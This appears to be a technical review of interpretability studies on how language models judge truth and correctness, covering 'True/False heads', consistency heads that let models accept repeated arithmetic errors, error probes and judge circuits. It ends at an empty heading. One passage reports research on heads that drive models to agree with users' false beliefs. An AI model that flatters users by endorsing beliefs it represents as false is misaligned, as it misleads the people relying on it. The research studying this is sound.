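Guessing would score 50%. Four numbers from about 0.1% of Vicuna-33B's heads were enough to close about 79% of the gap between guessing and the model's own score on SNLI, and about 90% on the Geometry of Truth subsets. The SNLI prompt only joined the two sentences with "So", without asking for a judgement.

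The comparison with the Vicuna models somewhat favours the heads, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples on SNLI, while the models saw only one solved example in the prompt.

A more important limitation is that Ni and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset and tested it on other statements from the same subset, so each classifier could learn a different rule. If a head became active on true statements about cities but on false statements about companies, two separate classifiers could each score well with it, even though the head would have no consistent connection to truth. A stricter test would be to train one classifier on GAR and apply it unchanged to the other datasets. It would also help to test four other heads from the same layers for comparison.

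In SNLI, the wording of the hypothesis often gives away the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple text classifier could predict many of the labels without seeing the premise, partly because of how people write contradictions, for example by adding "not". In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a small language model choosing between three labels scored 69.37% from the hypothesis alone. Some of the 87.07% may come from such hints, since a trained classifier will use any difference in the heads' activity that helps.

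Shared words can also mislead. "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply "The presidents saw the tourists", although every word of the second appears in the first. On sentence pairs like this from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), the language model BERT scored only 8%, even after training on many other examples in which word overlap was misleading. If the True heads respond when the words in two sentences match up, they might also fail on such pairs, but Ni and colleagues did not test this.

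### Truth or matching

In GAR's classification tasks, a statement is true if it matches the sentences before it. The model can judge "Tom has car" only by comparing it with the prompt, because the statement isn't a fact about the world. A head that detects matching pairs would therefore behave exactly like a head that detects truth.

In the three tasks that Ni and colleagues traced, the model had to connect items with their uses or categories, or cities with their countries, so matching took more than finding the same word twice. The heads therefore receive information that depends on the model's knowledge, but they could still only be comparing two pairs that other heads have put together.

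The False heads' behaviour on negated examples supports this interpretation. They were active on "Mary does not have apple", which was true, but if they represented falsehood they should have stayed inactive. They could still be detecting that the inner claim, "Mary has apple", is false while other components handle "not", which would be a sensible way to process negation. Even then, a detector that used the False heads to flag false sentences would flag this one by mistake.

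The result on Geometry of Truth is the best evidence against the matching interpretation. When Vicuna-33B reads "The city of Paris is in Germany", the prompt contains no other sentence about Paris, so the model can compare the statement only with what it has learned. The heads' activity still separated true from false statements with 76–97% accuracy, which rules out the idea that the heads respond only to evidence in the prompt.

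The True heads and False heads might still use a broader kind of matching. If early MLPs have already added "France" to the vector at "Paris", as they seem to do in recall, the heads could compare "France" with "Germany". Nobody has shown that this happens in Vicuna-33B, since Ni and colleagues traced the circuit only on GAR. If it does, the heads would be only as reliable as the model's memory. For example, a strong association between Sydney and Australia might activate the True heads on "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

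The heads might also respond to association directly, without comparing anything. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the text. It was 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words, so on these two subsets a measure of how familiar a statement sounds would be a good guide to whether it is true. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For instance, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

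These negated statements could have separated truth from association, but Ni and colleagues left them out, along with statements containing "and" or "or", because they considered logical operations beyond the scope of their analysis. They also left out number comparisons, which earlier work had attributed to MLPs rather than attention heads, and two subsets that were too difficult or too vague. This left four of the twelve subsets.

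Another useful test would put a false premise in the prompt. If the premise is "Paris is in Germany", the statement "Paris is in Germany" follows from it but is still false. Heads that match a statement against the prompt should respond as they do to a true statement, while heads that track facts about the world should not. GAR can't provide this test, because its premises about Tom and Lisa are neither true nor false outside the prompt.

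The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Ni and colleagues make. In Vicuna-33B, a few heads respond to whether the parts of a simple affirmative statement fit together, according to either the prompt or the model's stored knowledge. In GAR, the model uses this signal to answer "Yes" or "No".

### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated these experiments outside the Vicuna family. A few studies have examined other models on similar tasks, with mixed results.

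*A Implies B* (2024) examined how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B work out truth values from rules and facts in the prompt. A typical problem gives the rule "A or B implies C", says that A is true and B is false, and asks for the truth value of C. All three models had heads that find the relevant rule, heads that move information about it to the end of the prompt, heads that process the facts, and heads that select an answer. None of these resembled True heads or False heads. However, the study covered only the first word of the model's written proof, which names the fact the proof starts from, so it would have missed heads that produce a verdict later.

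Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a closer match in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine given numbers into a target number, for example to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model tries one calculation after another and marks each as right or wrong. When a calculation is right, some heads, nearly all of them in the first two-thirds of the model, attend to the target number in the prompt, and later MLPs promote words such as "success". Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. Switching off the MLP components linked to success made the model less certain but did not change its verdict. As in Vicuna-33B, attention heads make a comparison and later MLPs express the result. Here the heads compare the model's answer with a number in the prompt, so the study, if anything,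 supports the matching interpretation.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for heads that carry a "this is wrong" signal in twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One search compared the heads' output on true and false statements. The other compared their output when a user expressed a correct or an incorrect belief. In each model, 40–87% of the top heads in one search were also top heads in the other.

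These shared heads affect how often a model agrees with a user's false beliefs, but the model doesn't seem to need them to judge facts. When Pandey silenced them in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy at judging factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5-32B, and in Qwen3-8B it stayed at 50%, which is probably no better than guessing. Ni and colleagues changed far more verdicts with their reversal, but they replaced a signal with the wrong one, while Pandey only removed one. The heads may also be of different kinds, since Pandey selected them by what they write to the residual stream and not by where they attend.

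The same head can carry different information depending on the task. In five of Pandey's models, many of the same heads also responded when the model agreed or disagreed with a contested opinion, which has no factual answer. For opinions, they wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The activation values that Ni and colleagues used would not reveal this difference, because they measure only how strongly a head attends to a token.

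## Heads that check whether numbers match

The tests on GAR could not show whether the True heads and False heads respond to truth or only to matching. Arithmetic can separate the two, because results can match and still be wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues used examples like this to study four small models: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). All four seemed to judge a written solution mainly by whether its numbers matched.

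### One error, or the same error twice

Each prompt began with a request to check a piece of reasoning for mistakes, followed by a word problem (for example, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more) and a worked solution. The result appeared once in the working ("5 + 8 = 13") and once in the final answer ("Jane has 13 apples"). The prompt ended just before the verdict, so the model's next word would be "valid" or "invalid", or a similar pair such as "right" or "wrong".

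To create an error, the researchers changed one of the two results to another number from 10 to 19. For each kind of error, they generated 6,000 pairs of prompts from each of eight templates, one with the error and one without. Every sum added two single digits to make a two-digit result, so there were only 45 different sums and the first digit of the result was always 1.

To find the circuit behind the verdicts, they used edge attribution patching, which applies the approximation that Ni and colleagues used to edges, the connections from one component to another. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has about 85,000 edges at each token position, and three passes through the model are enough to estimate all their effects:

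estimated effect = (activation with the error − activation without it) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the gap between the logits of "valid" and "invalid" changes with a small change in the activation. If the activation is 0.9 with the error and 0.4 without it, and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is (0.9 − 0.4) × 2 = 1. The estimate is inaccurate if the gap doesn't change in proportion to the activation.

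For each template, fewer than 1,000 edges were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers then kept the edges that most or all of the templates shared. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this left 245 edges for errors in the working and 53 for errors in the final answer, with 49 edges in both sets. The model therefore seems to detect both kinds of error with mostly the same components. You would expect this if it compares the two results, because they differ whichever one is wrong.

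Most of the important edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Several attention heads there behave as a comparison would require. Qwen-2.5-1.5B processes numbers one digit at a time, and head 2 in layer 12 attends from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit in the working. On average, its attention is high only if the two digits are the same:

| Working | Final answer | Attention between the second digits | Is the solution right? |
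|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 | High | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | Low | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | Low | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | High | No |

Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads, and found several in every model. They also found heads that attend strongly to numbers that differ. In the first three rows, the head's attention correctly indicates whether the solution is right. In the last row, it responds as it does to a correct solution.

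If the models depend on these heads, they should miss an error that appears in both places. The table below gives the share of pairs that each model judged correctly. A pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the prompt with the error and accepts the one without it. Always answering "valid" would therefore score 0%, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Error in the working | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
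|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.53% | 59.03% | 12.39% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 98.99% | 98.53% | 3.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.67% | 86.44% | 12.27% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.51% | 89.44% | 40.98% |

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B was the best at detecting single errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. A test with only single errors would have made it look like an almost perfect judge of arithmetic.

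### Changing the verdict

To test whether the consistency heads cause the verdict, the researchers ran the models on repeated errors and replaced the attention weights of a few of these heads with weights from a prompt in which only the working was wrong. The heads then behaved as if the two results differed. Patching six of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's 336 heads made it reject many of the solutions it had accepted. Accuracy also rose considerably in the other models, with two heads patched in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, six in Llama-3.2-3B and five in Phi-3-Mini.

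This shows that a mismatch signal from a few heads can produce the verdict "invalid". It is weaker evidence of how much these heads normally contribute, because the researchers also multiplied the new weights by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights usually add up to 1, so the patched heads wrote a much stronger signal than they could without this scaling. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B these came from layers 1 to 27, while the consistency heads were all in layers 12 and 13. Other heads from those two layers would have been a fairer comparison.

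The circuits may also be incomplete. Edge attribution patching is an approximation and can miss relevant components, and the researchers searched for circuits only on prompts that the models had judged correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that a circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers without explaining its mistakes. In one test, GPT-2 small had to choose which of two people in a sentence receives an object. With the rest of the model set to average activations, four circuits made the same choice as the full model in 97.3–99.5% of the cases it got right, but in only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring attention heads that one circuit had left out raised its match with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new examples.

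The same could be true of the arithmetic circuits, since Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't check whether a circuit running alone also accepts repeated errors. Their case for consistency heads doesn't depend on the answer, though, because they used the heads' behaviour to predict a mistake not yet seen in the models, then found it in all four.

### The right sum arrives too late

When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the correct result every time, so an inability to add doesn't explain why they accept "5 + 8 = 16". However, the circuits that do the addition were mostly in higher layers than the consistency heads.

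Linear probes gave similar results. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict the correct sum from prompts that stated the wrong one twice. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. The model therefore represents the correct sum, 13, even when it accepts 16, but only after its middle layers have compared the two written numbers.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found the same late timing in Gemma 2 2B on sums of three-digit numbers. In the last few layers, probes could predict the first digit of the correct result with over 90% accuracy, even when the model was about to give a wrong answer. The timing suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves. If they were, they should have worked as soon as both numbers were available, but the result became readable only long after layer 5, where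 other probes could already read most digits of the two numbers almost perfectly.

The timing matters even though "5 + 8 =" comes well before the final answer in the text. A head in layer 12 can read only what the layers below it have written, at its own position and earlier ones. If the model finishes computing 13 in layer 22, a head in layer 12 can't read that result, even from a later position in the prompt. Heads above layer 22 could, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so the architecture allows a proper check, but the model doesn't seem to have learned one that it relies on.

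Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation well. It caught the most repeated errors, and its probes already had some success in the middle layers. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B fits less well, because it caught the fewest even though its probes also reached moderate accuracy in those layers. A model that has the right sum in time will probably still miss the error unless the heads that judge the solution use that sum.

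### Moving the result to an earlier layer

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the explanation by giving the early layers access to the result computed in later layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the layer 22 vector at the first digit of the result in the working and added it to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. In "5 + 8 = 16", for example, the model at the "1" has not yet processed the "6" and is predicting the next digit, which should be "3". Adding the vector therefore supplies information about the correct result at the position of the wrong digit, early enough for the middle layers to use it.

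This improved accuracy on repeated errors by "around 81%". The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, which would take accuracy from about 12% to about 93%. A relative gain of 81% would take it only to 22%, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of the gap between computing and validating as effectively closed. Accuracy on prompts with an error only in the working did not fall much.

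The same approach, with slightly different layers, brought large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but only a modest one in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers attribute the modest gain to the simplicity of their method. It may also be because Llama-3.2 treats "16" as a single token, so it never processes the "1" separately before predicting the second digit.

The repair supports the idea that these models fail because the right information arrives too late. It needed no further training, and the added vector came from the same model processing the same prompt. Assuming the researchers made the same addition to the correct prompts, the gain can't come from rejecting every solution, because a pair counts only if the model accepts the correct one.

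However, a layer 22 vector contains much more than a sum, and the experiment doesn't show which part of it changed the verdict. A good control would be to add the vector from a problem with a different result. If the model compares the written number with the one in the added vector, it should then reject correct solutions. Bertolazzi and colleagues report no such control, and they did not trace how the later layers use the added vector.

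The repair also works only if the model can compute the result internally. These models get every single-digit sum right, but for a long multiplication, layer 22 may not contain a correct result to move. The paper tests only addition and lists subtraction, multiplication, harder problems and larger models as open questions.

A less invasive approach is to read the late result with a probe and make the comparison outside the model. Sun and colleagues trained one probe to predict the answer Gemma was about to give and another to predict the correct answer, and flagged an error whenever the two disagreed. Most versions of this detector were over 90% accurate on simple sums, where guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on simple sums were still over 80% accurate on the steps of word problems that required only addition. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected up to 11% of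 the wrong ones, far fewer than the detector had found, without spoiling any right ones.

### When comparing numbers is the right procedure

The model that Lee and colleagues trained also compares written numbers, but the comparison is part of its task, CountDown, in which it must reach a target number. Training rewarded the model for correct answers in the right format, and the layout of its reasoning became so regular that the researchers could easily find the point just before each verdict.

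Lee and colleagues looked for heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had reached it, and found 33 among the model's 576. They call these previous-token heads because the heads attend to an earlier copy of the current number. On 300 problems that the model had solved, they switched off all 33 whenever the model was about to give a verdict. In nearly every case, it failed to recognise the correct solution and went on searching. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had almost the same effect. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, of up to 17 heads, that also stopped the model from recognising solutions.

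In one of their examples, the target was 46 and the model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46. But it miscalculated the result as 113 and rejected the attempt because 113 is not 46. Such a comparison checks whether the calculated result matches the target, not whether the calculation is right, so a miscalculation that happened to produce 46 would presumably have passed.

In CountDown, the target is correct by definition, so comparing the result with it is the right last step, though the arithmetic still has to be checked. In the problem about Jane's apples, the "16" in the working is part of what the model has to check, so agreement with it proves little. A consistency check is still useful there, because a solution whose two results differ must contain a mistake, but it becomes a shortcut when the model treats agreement as proof that the solution is right.

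Lee and colleagues distinguish verification based on the context, as in CountDown, from verification based on prior knowledge, such as judging "Paris is in Germany" without supporting text. Most tasks probably require the second kind. The researchers suspect that both kinds produce similar internal signals of success or failure, but they tested only the first.

The mechanism also seems less concentrated in more general models. In Qwen2.5-3B before the CountDown training, switching off the wider set of previous-token heads still disrupted verification, but switching off the three layer-17 heads had a smaller effect. Even with 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, usually identified a correct solution as correct after first rejecting it.

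### Larger reasoning models

A model that reasons in writing can get around the gap between computing and validating. If it writes "5 + 8 = 13" again while checking a solution, the result becomes part of its input, and every layer can use it for the text that follows. Nobody seems to have looked for consistency heads in large reasoning models, but two 2026 studies examined how such models, or ordinary models that write out their reasoning, handle errors.

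Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school word problems, the three models that were versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the mistake within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model concluded that the answer was $20 but then correctly answered $18. It would have answered $20 if it had only made its answer agree with its reasoning.

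The models may have solved the problem again when they wrote the final answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the flawed reasoning, and the models still reached the correct answer in some cases. This makes it less likely that they solved the problem again, although the reasoning may repeat enough of the question to let them do so.

The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. On unaltered problems of the same kind, the three models reached the right answer in only about 7–11% of the cases where their reasoning had gone wrong. The two recovery rates aren't directly comparable, because natural mistakes tend to occur on problems that are difficult for the model.

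Phan and colleagues also computed a "critique vector", the average difference in activations between runs that recovered from a planted mistake and normal runs. Adding it while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with planted errors raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. On ordinary benchmarks, the gains were mostly small.

The vector may partly represent a mismatch between the final answer and the reasoning, much like the signal from consistency heads. The two contradict each other in runs that recovered but agree in normal runs. Phan and colleagues showed that runs that recovered also differ internally from runs that kept the wrong answer, though both contain flawed reasoning. That difference could still come from a mismatch signal, because only the runs that recovered contain the contradiction.

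Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether models could use such internal signals to fix their mistakes. They trained probes on nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict whether a written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On new problems, AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But removing the error direction while the two Qwen models generated their solutions changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points. Mixing the 3-billion-parameter model's activations equally with those from a correct solution made its output incoherent and lowered its accuracy from 65% to zero.

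Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't control them. The failed patch is weak evidence for this because the model produced incoherent text, so we can't tell what the signal would otherwise do. Their task was also much harder than the one in the layer 22 repair. They tried to turn a wrong solution into a right one with activations from a different text, while Bertolazzi and colleagues only had to change a verdict, using a sum the model had already computed from the same prompt.

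## Whether judging and recalling use separate circuits

The small arithmetic models compared written numbers in their middle layers and finished calculating in later ones, so they judged and calculated with at least partly different components. Models might handle facts similarly, with one circuit that retrieves "France" after "Paris is in" and another that decides whether "Paris is in Germany" is true. To show this, researchers would have to remove the judging circuit and find that the model still recalls facts but can't judge them, then remove the retrieval circuit and find the reverse, ideally using the same facts in both tests.

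*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling recall circuits sharply lowered accuracy on factual questions but didn't affect reasoning on linguistic puzzles, while disabling reasoning circuits had the opposite effect. However, the study used only 30 questions of each kind, and solving a puzzle is not the same as judging whether a statement is true. Nobody seems to have published an equally clear result for judging and recalling.

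### Facts that models can judge but not recall

Models often judge a fact better than they recall it. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. They also trained smaller models on invented facts, then on unrelated ones. During the later training, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and settled at a higher level.

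When Calderon and colleagues reversed their questions, GPT-5's recall of stored facts fell from 82.9% to 74%. When given a list of answers to choose from, nine of the 13 models they tested did better on the reversed questions.

A model can even hold information that identifies a right answer it never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a probe to recognise right answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

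A model can also recall a fact correctly but misjudge it when asked whether it is true. In *RankAlign* (2025), Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

These gaps don't prove that models have separate circuits for judging and recalling. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. The proof concerns a scorer that measures how much an answer's probability has risen during training. Suppose training doubles the probability of a right answer from one in a million to two in a million and leaves the probabilities of the wrong answers unchanged. The scorer will rank the right answer first, but the model will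 almost never write it. The model then judges well and recalls badly, even though both abilities use the same output probabilities.

### One judgement in two answer formats

People often use language models to grade text, but a model's verdict can change with the answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-12B. The model rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because 3 is the midpoint of the scale. But the sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the model should have given a high rating and answered "Yes".

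Feldhus and colleagues suspected that models form a single judgement and then use separate components to convert it into the requested format. They tested this on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. The models had to judge grammar, decide whether one sentence follows from another, compare the meaning of two sentences, rate a chatbot's response, and rate how positive a review is.

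For each task, the researchers paired items that deserved opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They calculated the model's expected rating by averaging the numbers from 1 to 5, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a model that gives 3 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40% has an expected rating of 3.4. They then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in rating, using the same kind of approximation that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for arithmetic. The connections that contributed most formed the rating circuit.

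They then repeated the procedure on the same items with a question that called for a category, such as "Yes" or "No". They call the components that appeared in both circuits the Latent Evaluator. Those that appeared in only one are formatters, which turn the judgement into a number or a word. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three belonged to the evaluator, nine were rating formatters and five were yes/no formatters.

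The rating circuits were small and mostly faithful. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components.

Because the evaluator is defined as an overlap between circuits, it depends on how researchers trace and compare them. Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for ten pairs of items with a slower method that tests connections one at a time. These circuits shared only 2–3% of their connections with the original ones, though still well above chance. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem in small models trained to choose steps in proofs. Two models' circuits overlapped a lot or very little depending on whether they compared attention heads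 or connections, and on how they broke ties between equally ranked heads.

It is also unclear whether every component of the evaluator helps compute the judgement. The three shared heads in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits are in the last three layers and carry information from the end of the question to the position of the answer. They may only pass on a result that other components have already computed.

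### Moving a verdict between formats

If the evaluator represents a judgement the same way for ratings and labels, copying its activations from one format to the other should carry the verdict over. Feldhus and colleagues copied these activations from a prompt with a high rating into a prompt that the model would otherwise have answered with "No" or another negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict became positive in 99–100% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on the fifth. In the other four models, more than half of the verdicts changed in only two of 19 combinations of model and task.

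Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the formatters, which may not work with activity copied from a rating prompt. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might also depend on the format, and another of their experiments suggests that it does. They computed a direction, the average difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated sentences in the grammar task, and added it to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model rated whether one sentence follows from another. The average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. But when they took the direction from yes/no questions about similarity and added it while the model rated similarity, the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. The model's rating formatter had worked with a direction from another rating task, so the formatter alone doesn't explain this failure, and the evaluator's signal probably differs between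 formats.

The successful transfers may also have another explanation. The evaluator includes MLPs that process the words of the sentence, so copying its activations may partly replace the sentence the model is judging as well as the verdict.

Better evidence supports the idea that the written answer loses information. On sentence similarity, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings correlated with human scores at 0.71. Feldhus and colleagues found a direction inside one attention head, without using human scores for training, that reached 0.82. On reviews, however, the model's own ratings did better, at 0.90 compared with 0.78 for the direction.

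The wording of a question can also change what the model judges. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models often answered as if they had been asked whether X is true. Across four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain", they answered correctly 48.3% of the time when X was false. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, so most of the errors came from judging whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

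In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and Salim partly separated the two tasks by reducing the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. For false claims, accuracy at confirming the user's belief rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging the claim itself fell only from 83% to 80%. The model may have judged the claim before it started to answer, which would make attention to the claim less important during the answer. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

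### Removing the evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the evaluator does more than judge text. They combined the evaluators from the grammar, inference and similarity tasks, set the output of the resulting components to zero, and gave the models several knowledge tests, including CREAK, a set of true and false claims that combine facts about particular people, places or things with common sense. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs from outside the evaluator, and repeated this three times.

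The table shows accuracy on CREAK, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Model | Components removed | Before | Without the evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 81.5% | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 78.5% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 80.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 87.0% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
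| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 82.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues treat the evaluator as separate from knowledge if removing it does no more damage than removing random components. By that standard, the evaluator is separate from whatever all five models use on CREAK, apart from a difference of about one point in Llama-3.1-8B.

The result for Llama shows why this standard is too weak. Removing random components had already reduced the model to guessing, and accuracy can't fall much below that. Removing the evaluator would also lower accuracy to about 50% if it contained everything Llama needs to judge claims, but it could do the same if it contained only a few useful parts among many. A result of "no worse than random" is therefore almost uninformative when random removal leaves a model at chance.

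In Qwen2.5-7B, removing random components also led to guessing, with 48.0% accuracy, but the model still judged 84.0% of claims correctly without the evaluator. Even without a control, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't need the evaluator's ten components for CREAK. The comparison with random removal may exaggerate how unusual the evaluator is, because the random sets could include MLPs in the earliest layers, which a model may need for almost any task. The evaluator is mostly in the middle and late layers, so random components from those layers would have been a fairer control.

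The two Gemma models also judged claims about as well without the evaluator. Removing random components left their accuracy high enough that removing the evaluator could have caused a much larger drop, but it didn't. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is less certain because its accuracy varied widely between the three sets of random components.

If a model judges quality with a separate circuit, it should also be unable to rate text without that circuit. Feldhus and colleagues report that ratings collapsed when they disrupted the evaluator's connections. However, according to their appendix, they replaced the activations in that experiment with those from the item that deserved the opposite rating, instead of setting them to zero. This could change a rating by supplying the opposite verdict, so it doesn't show that a model with a zeroed evaluator would be unable to rate text. They also describe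 no random control for this experiment.

### A test without a verdict

Feldhus and colleagues use CREAK to test knowledge, but the model's task is to say whether a claim is true, which this report calls judging. They recognised that such tests may involve evaluation, so they added one that requires only recall. The models had to complete 300 sentences such as "The capital of X is", without answers to choose from. The facts came from a dataset called PopQA, and a completion counted as right if its first token was correct.

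| Model | Before | Without the evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall in the Qwen and Llama models doesn't depend on the evaluator, because removing it did no more damage than the control allowed for. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the evaluator removal and the control removal each destroyed almost all recall, so the comparison has the same problem as Llama's result on CREAK. These two models may well need the evaluator's components to recall facts.

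The Gemma results are more informative because removing random components did not lower recall. Without the evaluator, recall was 13 points lower than in the control for the 12-billion-parameter model and 16 points lower for the larger one. So some components that help these models rate text also help them recall facts. In Gemma-3-12B, these seem to be MLPs, since removing only the evaluator's three heads left recall at 60.0%. This fits the role of MLPs in retrieving facts.

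The three heads do matter on multiple-choice exams. Removing them lowered Gemma-3-12B's scores on three such exams by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. Removing the whole evaluator lowered the model's score on clinical knowledge from 79% to 18%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the removal probably affected both the model's knowledge and how it selects an option.

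Removing the so-called evaluator unexpectedly harmed recalling facts more than judging them in Qwen2.5-7B and both Gemma models. Without the same ten components, Qwen2.5-7B judged 84.0% of claims correctly but completed fewer than 5% of the sentences. The difference was smaller in the Gemma models, where recall fell by 11 to 13 points and accuracy on claims fell by at most one.

This is some evidence that models can judge facts without all the components they use for recall. But the claims and the sentences concern different facts, and judging a claim is easier than producing a name. A model whose memory has become less precise might therefore fail to name a capital but still reject an absurd claim about it. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the same facts in both forms and find components whose removal harms judging but not recall.

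### Overlap with the circuits for factual questions

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the connection between judging and knowledge in a second way. They traced the circuits that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B use on CREAK and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Then they measured how much of the evaluator appeared in each circuit. The ranges below come from different numbers of examples and different circuit sizes:

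| Circuit | Share of the evaluator in Gemma-3-12B | Share of the evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 71–92% | 36–64% |
| StrategyQA | 53–94% | 76–90% |

The overlap expected by chance is about 5%. Feldhus and colleagues interpret the difference on CREAK as a sign that rating and recall are more entangled in Gemma-3-12B. But the model has to give a verdict on both datasets, so the overlap could also come from components used to judge claims or prepare a one-word answer.

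The overlap also doesn't show that a model relies on the shared components to judge facts. Gemma-3-12B's circuit for CREAK contained most of the evaluator, yet removing the evaluator lowered the model's CREAK score by only one point. Other components may have taken over, as backup heads do in some models. The two experiments may also have used different versions of the evaluator, since the overlap percentages fit a set of 17 or 37 components in Gemma-3-12B, while the researchers removed only seven.

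### What the evaluator has to do with truth

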